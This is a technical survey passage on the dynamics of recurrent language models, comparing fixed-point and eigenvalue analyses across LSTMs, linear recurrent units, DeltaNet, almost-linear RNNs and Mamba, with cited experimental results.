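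Deciding which directions count as slow is also difficult in practice. Aitken and colleagues compared time constants with the average document length, 35 words for news items and 143 for Yelp reviews, and found a clear gap between the few slow directions and the rest. A language model has no such reference length, because it must retain some information for two tokens, some for a sentence and some for a whole chapter. If its time constants fill that range evenly, there is no natural cutoff, and the dimension of the manifold depends on where the analyst sets one.

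## LSTM language models

Nobody seems to have published a fixed-point analysis, like those of the text classifiers, for an LSTM trained to predict the next word. *xLSTM 7B* (2025) introduced a 7-billion-parameter language model built on a modernized LSTM, and reported that it performed about as well as other models of its size and ran faster than models based on Mamba or on Llama, a family of transformers. Nobody seems to have analyzed its dynamics either. Such an analysis could still be part of a paper on another subject, but it would be hard to find because "fixed point" is also used for other things. In *Approximate Fixed-Points in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021), for example, the term refers to a fast way to estimate hidden states so that a language model can train in parallel.

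The existing evidence comes from language models run without input, a network designed to be linear, and studies of single units.

### Why zero input is a poor stand-in for text

Zero input was a reasonable approximation of text in the sentiment networks because most words there were neutral, and Aitken and colleagues likewise studied only the fixed points at zero input. Next-word prediction has no neutral words. "The" adds nothing to a review's score, but it changes which words can come next, as do commas and full stops. A language model's average word vector may still lie near zero, but no token in the text has the same effect as that average.

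The update map therefore changes at every word in ways that matter. Vakilipourtakalou and Mou (2020) acknowledge in a footnote to *How Chaotic Are Recurrent Neural Networks?* that when the words come from a given sentence, the network isn't well defined as a single map applied repeatedly.

An analyst could linearize each token's map separately, but that would not be enough. A small disturbance $\Delta h_0$ passes through a different Jacobian at every token:

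$$\Delta h_T \approx J_T \, J_{T-1} \cdots J_1 \, \Delta h_0$$

With a constant input near a fixed point, all these matrices are the same, and the eigenvalues of one of them determine what happens to the disturbance in the long run. With changing inputs they don't. Suppose that two tokens $a$ and $b$ have the Jacobians

$$J_a = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 2 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_b = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 2 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

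Both matrices have 0.5 as their only eigenvalue, so if either token repeats, every disturbance dies out, with a time constant of about 1.4 tokens. But their product has an eigenvalue of about 4.5, so in a text that alternates $a$ and $b$, a disturbance grows by about that factor every two tokens. Examining the two tokens separately would wrongly suggest that the network is stable and forgets quickly. Trained LSTMs need not behave like this, but checking whether they do requires examining the matrix products.

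### Running a language model on nothing

Laurent and von Brecht (2016), in *A recurrent neural network without chaos*, trained an LSTM language model with 228 units on the Penn Treebank, a corpus of about a million words. They then set every input to zero and ran the network from two states that differed by at most $10^{-7}$ in each entry. The two runs agreed for a while and then diverged strongly, and neither settled into a repeating pattern. This behavior is chaotic, meaning that a tiny difference in the starting state completely changes the long-run course even though the rule is fixed. When they fed the same network real words, two runs that began far apart came together after about 70 words.

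So this network's behavior at zero input is a bad guide to its behavior on text. The second result also suggests that if a text draws different starting states onto one path, we should linearize around that path, which is different for every text, instead of around a fixed point.

Vakilipourtakalou and Mou found no chaos. They trained a vanilla RNN and an LSTM, each with a hidden state of 300 units, on the 400,000 words of *Anna Karenina*, and ran each network about 15,000 times from different starting points. At zero input, every run of both networks ended at a single stable fixed point. In a second experiment, each network received its own most probable word as the next input, which made it a closed system with one map, and every run ended in a cycle. The LSTM's cycles averaged 3 words before training and 4,018 words after 40 passes through the training data.

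They contacted the earlier researchers, reproduced chaos with certain weights, and concluded that it does not occur in networks with random or well-trained weights. This doesn't fully refute the earlier result, because the 228-unit network was also a trained language model. The two groups used different corpora and training procedures, and either could explain the discrepancy. Similar networks trained for the same task can apparently behave very differently at zero input, so the task probably doesn't depend much on that behavior.

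The single fixed point also doesn't rule out line attractors like those in the sentiment networks. Vakilipourtakalou and Mou ran the networks for 2,000 to 20,000 steps and looked at where they ended up. Over 20,000 steps, a state on a line of slow points with a time constant of 1,000 tokens would lose all but two billionths of its displacement, so it too would seem to end at one point. A search for states with a small $q$ would find such a line.

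### A language model with one attractor

Laurent and von Brecht also built a network that cannot be chaotic at zero input. Their chaos-free network keeps two of the LSTM's gates and a single state vector:

$$h_t = \theta_t \odot \tanh(h_{t-1}) + \eta_t \odot \tanh(W x_t)$$

The forget gate $\theta_t = \sigma(U_\theta h_{t-1} + V_\theta x_t + b_\theta)$ and the input gate $\eta_t$, which has the same form, lie between 0 and 1.

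At zero input, only the first term remains. Since tanh never exceeds 1 in size and the gate is below 1, every entry of the state stays between −1 and 1 after the first step. This bounds the argument of the gate, so the gate never exceeds some number smaller than 1. Because tanh never increases the size of a number, each entry shrinks by at least that factor at every step. Every starting state therefore decays to zero, which is the network's only attractor. Laurent and von Brecht extend this proof to several layers.

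The comparison was between the network and LSTMs with the same number of parameters. The measure was perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

| Corpus and model size | LSTM | Chaos-free network |
|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank, 5 million parameters | 105.1 | 106.3 |
| Penn Treebank, 20 million, with dropout | 74.3 | 74.9 |
| Penn Treebank, 50 million, with dropout | 71.8 | 72.2 |
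| Text8 (Wikipedia text), 46.4 million | 139.9 | 142.0 |

(Dropout switches off random units during training to prevent overfitting.) The chaos-free network was always slightly worse, by at most 1.5 percent.

Given this result, a fixed-point search at zero input would find only the origin, whether the network was well trained or untrained. Fixed points alone therefore can't explain how this model predicts words. Linearizing at the origin is more informative, because the Jacobian of a layer there is diagonal, with entries $\sigma(b_\theta)$. Each unit therefore has its own time constant, determined by its forget-gate bias. Laurent and von Brecht started training with a bias of 1, which gives an eigenvalue of 0.73 and a time constant of about three tokens.

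Training lengthened some of these memories considerably. Laurent and von Brecht fed a trained two-layer network 1,000 words, followed by zeros, and tracked the ten slowest units of each layer. The first layer kept its information for about 10 to 20 steps and the second for about 100. In real text, the term $V_\theta x_t$ changes the forget gate at every word, so the decay can be faster or slower than it was with zeros. They call the dynamics "inherently more interpretable" than an LSTM's, which is fair for the decay, but they did not work out what any of the slow units had stored. They caution that tasks with longer dependencies than word-level language modeling might need something richer.

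### One linear map per character

The token-specific maps can also be the whole model. Foerster, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Input Switched Affine Networks*, a group that included Sussillo, trained a network with the update

$$h_t = W_{x_t} h_{t-1} + b_{x_t}$$

Every character $x$ has its own matrix $W_x$ and offset $b_x$, and the recurrence has no nonlinearity. The main model processed Wikipedia text in an alphabet of 26 letters and a space, so it had 27 affine maps acting on 216 hidden units.

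With about 1.28 million parameters, the switched linear network matched an LSTM despite having no nonlinearity. Its cross-entropy was 1.58 bits per character, against 1.59 for the LSTM (lower is better). A linear network that used one matrix for all characters did much worse, at 3.1 bits, close to the 3.3 of a model that treats each earlier character as independent evidence. Adding a nonlinear readout reduced this only to 2.15 bits. For text, then, much of the computation lies in how each token changes the map, which an analysis with a constant input leaves out.

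What Foerster and colleagues got in return was an exact account of every prediction. The character at position $s$ contributes

$$W_{\text{ro}} \left( W_{x_t} W_{x_{t-1}} \cdots W_{x_{s+1}} \right) b_{x_s}$$

to the scores for the next character at position $t$, where $W_{\text{ro}}$ is the readout matrix. This is the product of Jacobians from above, with no approximation in it. After "annual reve", for example, the letters "reve" alone favor an "r", as in "reverse". The contribution of "annual" tips the balance to "n", as in "revenue". On average the contributions faded at two rates, quickly over about ten characters and slowly after that, and most of the gain in prediction quality came from those ten characters. Foerster and colleagues suggest that the fast rate reflects memory within a word and the slow one memory across words.

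Their analysis barely used fixed points, although they are easy to compute here. The fixed point of character $x$ is $(I - W_x)^{-1} b_x$, if the inverse exists. The products were more useful because text seldom repeats one character for long.

The states were also less compact than in the sentiment networks. The switched network spread its variance more evenly across its 216 dimensions than vanilla RNNs and GRUs did on the same text. Foerster and colleagues fully reverse-engineered only a 35-unit network that performed a toy task, counting the nesting depth of two kinds of parentheses. They found coordinates in which each of its matrices moved a counter up or down by one.

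The design scaled badly with the size of the alphabet. When the tokens were pairs of characters, the network needed 729 maps, and an LSTM of equal size did better, at 3.4 bits per pair against 3.55. On the Billion Word Benchmark, which has far more varied characters, the best LSTM reached 1.1 bits per character with 44 million parameters, against 1.36 for the switched network with 41 million. Foerster and colleagues write that word-level models with "enormous vocabularies may require some additional logic to scale". With 50,000 words and 650 hidden units, the matrices alone would have 21 billion entries.

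### Slow variables in single units

While dynamical analysis stayed with classifiers, other researchers found slow variables in LSTM language models by examining units one at a time. The best-known example is the sentiment unit that Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) reported in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They trained a single-layer multiplicative LSTM with 4,096 units to predict the next byte in 82 million Amazon product reviews, then trained a simple classifier on its final state to label IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. A threshold on the sentiment unit alone classified 92.30 percent of the IMDB reviews correctly, compared with 92.88 percent for a classifier that used all 4,096 units.

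To test the unit's effect, they held it at 1 or −1 while the model generated text. The reviews came out mostly positive or mostly negative, respectively, although some of the negative ones contained a positive sentence. This shows that the unit influences the model's output. Because the experiment did not ablate the unit, it does not show how much next-byte prediction would suffer without it.

The sentiment unit resembles the line attractor of the sentiment classifiers, but it appeared in a network trained without sentiment labels. Radford and colleagues did not measure how long the unit holds its value. In their plots it follows the local sentiment of a review, and they suspect that a byte-level model relies mainly on the last few sentences of a long review. Such a model updates its state more than a hundred times over a twenty-word sentence, so the unit probably changes slowly compared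 with the rest of its network but too quickly to hold sentiment across a long document.

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, used ablation to study how an LSTM chooses the correct verb form in phrases such as "the boys near the car greet". The network must keep track of the plural subject while it reads a singular noun. They took an existing model with two layers of 650 units and a vocabulary of 50,000 words, trained on Wikipedia. They set each unit to zero in turn and measured how often the network still gave the correct verb form the higher probability. The two units with the largest effect were both in the second layer. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, and a dash means that accuracy fell by less than 10 percent.

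| Test sentences | Intact | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The boy greets" | 100 | – | – |
| "The boys near the car greet" | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| "The boy near the cars greets" | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| Agreement sentences taken from real text | 93.9 | 75.3 | – |

Without unit 776, the network performs at chance on verb agreement when a singular noun separates a plural subject from its verb. Unit 988 has the same role for singular subjects. Neither unit matters much when the verb directly follows the subject, because the network has a second, faster store for those cases. Lakretz and colleagues identified ten units that track whether the most recent noun is singular or plural, and removing them hurt performance on these sentences more than removing random sets of ten units did. An analysis of slow points might find units 776 and 988 but would probably miss the ten fast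 units.

How the two units hold their value matters even more for the method. In an LSTM, if we ignore the route through $h_{t-1}$, the derivative of a cell with respect to its own previous value is its forget gate $f_t$. In units 776 and 988, the forget gate stays near 1 and the input gate near 0 between subject and verb. Much of that control comes from a third unit, 1150. Its activity rises at the subject, persists through the clause and drops after the verb. Its connections to the two number units are among the strongest they receive, and they are positive to the forget gates and negative to the input gates. The number units change slowly while unit 1150 is active, and their gates let in a new value once that unit's activity turns negative.

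A time constant in this network therefore depends on the network's state. A slow-point search at zero input might land where unit 1150 is off, suggesting that grammatical number fades within a few words, or where it is on, suggesting that number lasts indefinitely, and each result would be right for part of a sentence.

Chien, Zhang and Honey (2020), in *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models*, measured memory in the same LSTM without looking for any particular function. They gave the network the same passage after two different openings and recorded how quickly the difference in each second-layer unit's activation faded. About 70 percent of the 635 units they could measure had a timescale under 3 words, and only about 13 percent had one above 7. Unit 1150 had a timescale of about 7 words, and the number units about 3. Three words is short for units that carry a subject's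 number across a phrase, but the shared passages began after ", and", where a new clause often introduces a new subject whose number overwrites the old value.

Chien and colleagues found that when the opening ended with a full stop instead, most units had a timescale near zero, so one token cleared most of the memory they had measured. Because the network is input-driven, each token applies its own map. The map for a full stop must contract nearly every direction that the maps for ordinary words preserve, so no single set of eigenvalues can describe the network's memory.

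Chien and colleagues also report that almost all of the long-timescale units have no known function, although they showed that some of them matter. Removing one densely interconnected group that included many long-timescale units lowered accuracy on all words, and removing another group lowered it only on the last words of sentences. Similar tests on a GRU and a smaller LSTM also found few long-timescale units, but not the same link between a unit's timescale and its connections.

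The number of slow units can exceed the number of slow variables, because several units can share one slow direction, as in the two-unit example. Finding these directions requires the Jacobian.

### What grows with the vocabulary

The Jacobian is small enough to compute and analyze in full. The network that Lakretz and colleagues studied has two layers, each with a cell vector and an output vector of 650 numbers, so its full hidden state has 2,600. The recurrent Jacobian is a 2,600 by 2,600 matrix, which takes up 27 megabytes at four bytes per entry. Computing its eigenvalues and eigenvectors takes roughly $4 \times 10^{11}$ operations, or seconds to perhaps a minute on one machine. A slow-point search with 500 starting states and 10,000 optimization steps each takes about $10^{14}$ multiplications, or minutes on a modern graphics processor. Repeating the sentiment-network analysis on this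 network, with one constant input, would take an afternoon.

Computing one Jacobian for each of the 50,000 words, each at a single state, produces 338 billion entries, or about 1.4 terabytes. At ten seconds per Jacobian, finding the eigenvalues would take six days on one machine. That is feasible, but reading the results is not, since a person spending one minute on each Jacobian would need about 21 working weeks. Using 500 reference states would raise the number of Jacobians to 25 million. Word order also matters, and there are 2.5 billion ordered pairs of words, without counting longer phrases.

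A larger state also makes the numerical part harder, since finding all the eigenvalues takes a thousand times as much computation when the state has ten times as many numbers. But standard methods can find the few slowest directions of a large matrix without computing the rest. No comparable shortcut exists for understanding thousands of maps, unless the maps resemble one another.

The 50,000 word maps of the Lakretz network may well share structure. A word enters the network only through a vector of 650 numbers, so the maps form a smooth family with at most 650 degrees of freedom. Words that play similar roles should have similar maps. In the switched network of Foerster and colleagues, vowels had offsets similar to one another, as did consonants, in the part of the state that the readout uses. The sentiment GRU likewise needed only a few correction matrices for its modifier words.

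This suggests an experiment that nobody seems to have run on an LSTM language model. A researcher would take a few hundred states that the network visits while it reads, compute the Jacobian at each state for every word in the vocabulary, and count how many basic patterns it takes to rebuild those matrices to a given accuracy. If a few dozen are enough, a person could describe them one by one, for example that full stops clear most units or that singular nouns write to one cell. If it takes several hundred, the description would be nearly as long as the model. A program can update a running summary instead of storing the matrices, so a university laboratory could easily run the experiment.

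## Linear recurrent units, whose fixed points are known in advance

Each layer of a linear recurrent unit (LRU) multiplies its old state by the same matrix Λ for every token, so tokens differ only in what they add to the state. LRUs therefore avoid the LSTM's problem of having too many maps to analyze.

Orvieto and colleagues built the LRU by simplifying S4, the structured state space sequence model. S4 starts from a continuous-time system, $\dot h = Ah + Bu$, whose matrix $A$ comes from HiPPO, a method for summarizing the input so far with polynomials. Holding each input constant for a step of length Δ turns an eigenvalue $a$ of $A$ into the per-token factor $e^{\Delta a}$. A variant called S4D makes $A$ diagonal. S4 runs a separate small system for each channel of a layer, while S5 uses one system that reads all the channels. The LRU skips continuous time and trains the per-token factors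 directly.

Restricting the recurrence to a diagonal matrix loses very little generality. Zucchet and Orvieto (2024) point out in *Recurrent neural networks* that a randomly initialized square matrix has a full set of complex eigenvectors with probability one. Using these eigenvectors as coordinates makes the recurrence diagonal, and the input and output weights change to compensate. Guan, Kubota and colleagues (2025) argue in *Memory Determines Learning Direction* that S4 and S4D are equivalent in theory, because the eigenvalues alone determine how well such a layer can recover its past inputs.

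### The search becomes a line of algebra

Suppose the input stays at $u$, and let $B$ include the LRU's scaling vector. A fixed point satisfies $h^* = \Lambda h^* + Bu$, so

$$h^* = (I - \Lambda)^{-1} B u, \qquad h^*_j = \frac{(Bu)_j}{1 - \lambda_j}$$

The inverse exists because every eigenvalue of an LRU has magnitude less than 1. Each input therefore has exactly one fixed point, and it is stable.

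Suppose two directions have the eigenvalues of the earlier two-unit example, 0.999 and 0.5, and each token adds 1 to both. The fixed point is $(1/0.001,\ 1/0.5) = (1000, 2)$. Starting from zero, the state is at about $(9.96, 1.998)$ after ten tokens. It has nearly reached the fixed point along the fast direction but has covered only about 1 percent of the distance along the slow one, so in text the fixed point again gives little information about a slow direction. The eigenvalues are more useful, since a token read $k$ steps ago contributes exactly $\Lambda^k B x$ to the current state, without the error that accumulated in the linearized sentiment LSTM.

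The drawback is that no token can clear the memory. Chien and colleagues found that a full stop erased most of what their LSTM's units had retained, but an LRU's first layer forgets at the same rate at every token, including a full stop. That layer also cannot reproduce Sussillo and Barak's three-bit memory as eight stable states, because at zero input its state always decays to zero.

### Eigenvalues of a whole stack

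In a stack of two recurrent layers,

$$h^{(1)}_t = \Lambda_1 h^{(1)}_{t-1} + B_1 x_t, \qquad h^{(2)}_t = \Lambda_2 h^{(2)}_{t-1} + B_2\, g\big(h^{(1)}_t, x_t\big)$$

where $g$ is everything that happens between the two recurrences, including any connection that carries the token's vector around the first layer. Treat the two hidden states as one long vector and differentiate with respect to its previous value. With $G_t$ for the derivative of $g$ with respect to $h^{(1)}_t$, the recurrent Jacobian is

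$$J_t = \begin{pmatrix} \Lambda_1 & 0 \\ B_2 G_t \Lambda_1 & \Lambda_2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The upper right block is zero because the second layer never feeds back into the first. The determinant of a block triangular matrix is the product of the determinants of its diagonal blocks, so the eigenvalues of $J_t$ are those of $\Lambda_1$ together with those of $\Lambda_2$. Each additional layer adds a row of the same kind, so the eigenvalues of the whole model are those of its layers, for every token and every state, and can be listed without running the model.

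The product of such matrices over $T$ tokens keeps the zero block and has $\Lambda_1^T$ and $\Lambda_2^T$ on the diagonal. Alternating tokens therefore can't make a disturbance grow in the long run, as they could in an LSTM, but a large coupling block can still amplify a disturbance temporarily as it moves up through the layers.

A stack of these layers also has a single fixed point under constant input. The first layer settles, so the input to the second layer settles and the second layer does too, and so on up the stack, provided the nonlinear blocks are continuous. A search at constant input would therefore find one stable point in a model of any depth, trained or untrained.

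This result is derived from the layer equations, and the published equations agree with it. Guan and colleagues write S4 in nearly the same form, but each layer reads the output of the one below a step later. This delay removes the factor $\Lambda_1$ from the coupling block and does not change the eigenvalues. In *Eigenvalues as a Metric for Memory Dynamics in Sequence Models*, Rickenbach, Trisovic and colleagues (2025) prove the one-layer version, in which the product of the eigenvalues at the tokens between an input and a later output determines how strongly the input affects that output. They call their analysis component-wise and leave the dynamics of the full model to future work.

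What a stack computes depends on the couplings between its layers. Suppose a stream of zeros and ones enters a first layer with eigenvalue 0.4, which adds each token to its state, and a second layer has eigenvalue 0.999. If $g$ passes the first state on unchanged, each 1 eventually adds about 1.67 to the second layer, which then holds a slowly fading count of the ones. If $g$ instead outputs 1 when the first state exceeds 1.3 and 0 otherwise, which a small feed-forward block can approximate closely, the second layer counts adjacent pairs of ones. This is because a 1 that follows a 0 leaves the first state below 1.27, while a 1 that follows a 1 leaves it at 1.4 or more. The two models compute different things even though they have the same spectrum and the same single stable point at zero input.

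Orvieto and colleagues use Koopman theory to argue that linear recurrences interleaved with nonlinear feed-forward blocks can approximate highly nonlinear systems. So the computation of a network built from LRUs is still nonlinear, but the nonlinearity is in the feed-forward blocks, which fixed-point analysis of the recurrence doesn't cover.

### Whether trained eigenvalues reveal the task

If training sets the eigenvalues to suit the task, an analyst could still infer from them how long the task requires the model to retain information.

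Guan and colleagues tested something close to this by freezing the eigenvalues. They used S4D on the Long Range Arena, a benchmark of six tasks with long inputs, such as nested list operations, byte-level film reviews, and images fed in pixel by pixel. They initialized the eigenvalues in five ways, two that approximated HiPPO's eigenvalues and three, including a random draw, that were not designed to. They then either trained the eigenvalues with the other parameters or kept them frozen, with six random seeds per condition and all other settings the same. The table gives the best seed's test accuracy, in percent, for one of the HiPPO-based initializations and for the random one.

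| Task | HiPPO-based, trained | HiPPO-based, frozen | Random, trained | Random, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List operations | 59.4 | 58.5 | 55.2 | 53.5 |
| Text | 85.3 | 85.7 | 85.7 | 84.5 |
| Retrieval | 86.3 | 90.6 | 90.3 | 90.1 |
| Image | 86.4 | 87.3 | 82.0 | 73.3 |
| Pathfinder | 91.0 | 89.9 | 87.0 | 82.4 |
| PathX | 92.2 | 93.2 | 87.7 | 82.0 |

They report that freezing well-chosen eigenvalues beat training them on five of the six tasks. Comparing best seeds, it did so on only four. On Pathfinder only the worst seed improved, from 87.7 to 88.9 percent. The margins are also about a point or less everywhere except Retrieval, where trained eigenvalues were unstable and the worst seed fell to 76.0 percent. It is safer to conclude that frozen eigenvalues did as well as trained ones, but even that weakens the idea that the task can be read from the spectrum, because one set of eigenvalues,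 chosen without reference to the task, worked both for film reviews and for tracing paths through images.

The spectrum does matter, since frozen random eigenvalues scored 14 points lower on Image and 11 lower on PathX than frozen HiPPO-based ones. Guan and colleagues explain this with a measure of how accurately a linear readout can recover the input from τ steps ago. Summed over all delays, this measure can't exceed the number of state dimensions, so a layer with longer memory recovers inputs less precisely. If the measure is zero at some delay, the gradient contains no information about inputs that old, so training can't learn to use them. They therefore recommend starting with the longest possible memory, except for tasks that need only very short memory, where frozen long-range eigenvalues would waste capacity.

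Zucchet and Orvieto give another reason why a trained spectrum may reflect its starting point. For uncorrelated inputs of unit variance, the mean squared sensitivity of a state to its own eigenvalue is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{dh_t}{d\lambda}\right)^2\right] = \frac{1+\lambda^2}{(1-\lambda^2)^3}$$

which is about 260 at λ = 0.9 and about 250 million at 0.999. A small change to a slow eigenvalue has an enormous effect on the state, so gradient descent has trouble tuning exactly the eigenvalues an analyst cares about most. The LRU's input scaling and double exponential reduce the problem without removing it.

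Rickenbach and colleagues viewed eigenvalues more favorably. They compared six architectures, including S4, the LRU, Mamba-2 (a successor of Mamba) and softmax attention. They rewrote attention as a linear recurrence with a single eigenvalue that changes with each token. The tasks were three from the Long Range Arena, next-word prediction on WikiText-103, and MQAR, in which the model reads 64 key-value pairs within 512 tokens and must return the value paired with a given key. The WikiText models had 35 to 42 million parameters and the others 0.3 to 6.7 million. Scores are percentages of correct answers, except on WikiText, where they are perplexities.

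| Task | S4 | LRU | Mamba-2 | Softmax attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images (CIFAR-10) | 89.0 | 68.9 | 66.6 | 32.8 |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 81.5 | 86.1 | 86.8 | 62.1 |
| List operations | 55.5 | 40.1 | 53.9 | 39.7 |
| MQAR | < 1.5 | < 1.5 | > 99.0 | > 99.0 |
| WikiText perplexity | 74.3 | 60.9 | 40.1 | 34.4 |

On the Long Range Arena tasks, the models that did well had many eigenvalues close to 1. On MQAR and WikiText, where a model must keep a few items and drop the rest, the successful models also had many near 0. S4 and the LRU rarely had any near 0, and they did badly on both tasks. Training also moved S4's eigenvalues, whose magnitudes mostly started between 0.5 and 1 and ended with a sharp peak around 1.

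Rickenbach and colleagues changed the spectrum directly by fixing the step size in Mamba-2 so that its decay no longer depended on the input. The eigenvalues stayed close to 1, and the model then performed much like S4 on list operations. This is better evidence than a correlation across six architectures that differ in many other ways.

Still, the spectra separate only two broad kinds of task, those that require keeping everything and those that require selection. Image and review classification both gave a peak near 1. Rickenbach and colleagues also examined softmax attention models pretrained by other researchers. These scored far higher than the group's own models but had very similar spectra. The group cites Cecilia Jarne (2022), who showed that recurrent networks with different eigenvalue distributions can solve the same temporal task. Training may shape a spectrum to the memory a task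 needs even though many other spectra would have worked, so the group's results are consistent with the frozen-eigenvalue results.

For language models, the time constants may reveal little. *Optimal Decay Spectra for Linear Recurrences* (Cao, 2026) assumes that each doubling of the context adds about the same amount of information about the next token. It follows that time constants should be spaced geometrically from one token up to the length of the context. With 32 of them between 1 and 2,048 tokens, each would be about 28 percent longer than the one before. Cao imposed this spacing, together with a rule that stretches it as the text gets longer, on language models of 180 and 440 million parameters, and reports consistently better scores on standard language tests. The assumption is an idealization, and it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the spacing and how much from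 the stretching. But if the assumption is roughly right, a good language model's time constants fill the whole range evenly on a logarithmic scale, which leaves no natural cutoff for deciding which directions count as slow.

### Where the spectrum does limit the computation

The sign of an eigenvalue can determine whether a network is able to do a task. The standard example is parity, which asks whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. A network can solve it by storing a single number $h$, which starts at 0, stays the same when the network reads a 0, and becomes $1 - h$ when it reads a 1. The state $h$ is then 1 after an odd number of ones and 0 after an even number. Under a constant input of ones, this map has a fixed point at 1/2 with eigenvalue −1, and the state alternates between 0 and 1, on either side of the fixed point.

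Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, prove that no linear recurrent network of finite depth and finite precision can solve parity at every length if all the eigenvalues of its update matrices are real and non-negative. The proof uses an input of all ones. With non-negative eigenvalues, the state eventually either settles or grows in one direction, so at finite precision the output stops changing while the correct answer keeps alternating. The result covers models whose update depends on the input, including Mamba, whose decay factors lie between 0 and 1. Counting modulo 3, or any other number that isn't a power of two, requires some product of the update matrices to have a complex eigenvalue.

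An LRU may have negative and complex eigenvalues, so this theorem doesn't show that it can't compute parity, but the settling argument for stacks does. Every eigenvalue has magnitude below 1, so on a string of ones the difference between the states for odd and even counts shrinks with each token until it falls below the computer's precision.

As a small fix, Grazzi and colleagues replaced Mamba's decay factor $s$ with $2s - 1$, which extends its range down to −1 without extra computation. They made the equivalent change to DeltaNet, a linear recurrent model with the update matrix $I - \beta k k^\top$, where the vector $k$ and the number β depend on the input. They trained the models on sequences of 3 to 40 symbols and tested them on sequences of 40 to 256. The scores below are the best of three runs, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

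| Model and eigenvalue range | Parity | Modular arithmetic | Modular arithmetic with brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba, 0 to 1 | 0.000 | 0.095 | 0.123 |
| Mamba, −1 to 1 | 1.000 | 0.241 | 0.116 |
| DeltaNet, 0 to 1 | 0.017 | 0.314 | 0.194 |
| DeltaNet, −1 to 1 | 1.000 | 0.971 | 0.260 |

DeltaNet gains more from the extended range because its matrices aren't diagonal. Diagonal matrices give the same product in any order, but the order of swaps matters. With three cups in a row, swapping the first two and then the last two gives a different arrangement from making the same swaps in the other order. DeltaNet's extended matrix can be exactly a swap, with $k$ proportional to $(1, -1, 0)$ for the first two cups. On a harder version with five objects, a single extended DeltaNet layer learned to track any sequence of swaps. A five-layer DeltaNet with the original range generalized only slightly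 beyond its training length, and Mamba did poorly with either range.

With these swaps, an analyst must also go back to examining products of matrices, as with the LSTM, a difficulty that linear layers had removed. There are ten ways to swap two of five objects, and all ten matrices have the same eigenvalues, four equal to 1 and one equal to −1. Only the eigenvectors show which objects change places. The eigenvalues of the matrices for single tokens also do not determine those for a sequence. Each of the two cup swaps has eigenvalues 1, 1 and −1, but their product, which moves every cup, has two complex eigenvalues.

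Designers of later models disagree about whether that trade is worthwhile. Karuvally, Keller and colleagues (2025) keep diagonal updates in *Bridging Expressivity and Scalability with Adaptive Unitary SSMs*, but let the input set the eigenvalues anywhere on the complex unit circle. Rotating the state by $1/k$ of a turn at each 1 in the input counts the 1s modulo $k$. They prove that alternating such layers with Mamba layers can recognize every regular language that a diagonal model can be expected to recognize, but not solve the five-object problem in general. They argue that non-diagonal updates scale poorly. Grazzi and colleagues point instead to Gated DeltaNet and RWKV-7, which mix diagonal and non-diagonal updates.

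Predicting ordinary text seems to require little of this. Grazzi and colleagues trained DeltaNet models of 340 million and 1.3 billion parameters and a Mamba model of 370 million on 100 billion tokens of web text, each with both ranges. The extended range made validation perplexity slightly worse but improved DeltaNet's perplexity on code and mathematics. The probing studies discussed later address whether pretrained Mamba models track states in some other way.

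### Recurrences with a few nonlinear units

Between the LRU and the LSTM lies a network that keeps some nonlinearity in the recurrence and rations it. An almost-linear recurrent network computes

$$h_t = A h_{t-1} + W \phi_P(h_{t-1}) + c$$

where $\phi_P$ applies the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, to the last $P$ entries of the state and leaves the others alone. The pattern of which ReLU units are on divides the state space into at most $2^P$ regions. Inside region σ the update is exactly $F_\sigma h_{t-1} + c$, where $F_\sigma$ is $A$ plus the columns of $W$ that are switched on. The LRU's formula then works region by region:

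$$h^*_\sigma = (I - F_\sigma)^{-1} c$$

The result counts as a fixed point only if it lies inside region σ. Unlike a linear layer, this network can have several stable fixed points. An analyst can still find them all by algebra if there aren't too many regions.

Brenner and colleagues (2024) introduced the design to reconstruct chaotic systems from data. According to Tamura and Tanaka's *From Redundancy to Minimality* (2026), the 2024 study found that surprisingly few ReLU units were enough, and that low-capacity networks reliably recovered minimal descriptions of the classic three-variable Lorenz and Rössler systems. Brenner and Koppe (2026) then trained networks with different values of $P$ on a range of sequence-modeling tasks to see when a task needs nonlinear recurrence and what the nonlinearity does.

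Tamura and Tanaka derive a lower bound on $P$, the number of ReLU units. Under mild conditions each region holds at most one fixed point, so a task with $Q$ fixed points needs at least $Q$ regions and at least $\log_2 Q$ ReLU units, rounded up. The three-scroll Chua system, a chaotic circuit with five fixed points, needs at least five regions and three units. Eight stable memories also need at least three units. Reproducing all 26 points that Sussillo and Barak found in their three-bit network would need at least five, whereas all 1,000 units in their network were nonlinear.

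Small networks of this kind are hard to train, which weakens any estimate of how much nonlinearity a task needs. If a network with three ReLU units fails, the task may need more units, or training may have missed a solution. Tamura and Tanaka therefore start with ten ReLU units on the Chua system, compute the fixed points, and turn selected ReLU units into linear ones as long as no two fixed points fall into the same region. They then retrain the smaller network from the larger one's weights. On Chua systems with three to five scrolls, another chaotic system, and two- and three-bit memories, this method found minimal networks much more often than direct training did.

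The result can be drawn as a diagram with a handful of regions, the fixed point in each, and arrows for the moves between them. The diagram stays this simple only if $P$ is small. A stack of LRUs with ReLU blocks is also exactly affine once the on-off pattern is given, but six blocks of 1,000 units allow $2^{6000}$ patterns. A similar description of a language model would be readable only if the patterns that occur on real text were few or fell into groups that behave alike. The tasks in Tamura and Tanaka's paper have only a handful of fixed points, so they are too small to show whether either condition holds for language.

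## Mamba's recurrent state, token by token

An LRU layer's memory decays at the same rate at every token, whereas a Mamba layer computes its decay rate from its input. A full stop can therefore erase a memory that a run of filler words would leave almost intact. An analyst has to run the model on a text to find its time constants, because the weights alone don't determine them. Within one layer, though, the arithmetic is simple enough to do most of a fixed-point analysis by hand.

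### Decay that depends on the text

Each Mamba layer spreads its input over several thousand channels, and each channel keeps a state of 16 numbers. One of these numbers, $h$, follows a rule in continuous time:

$$\frac{dh}{ds} = -a\,h + b\,x$$

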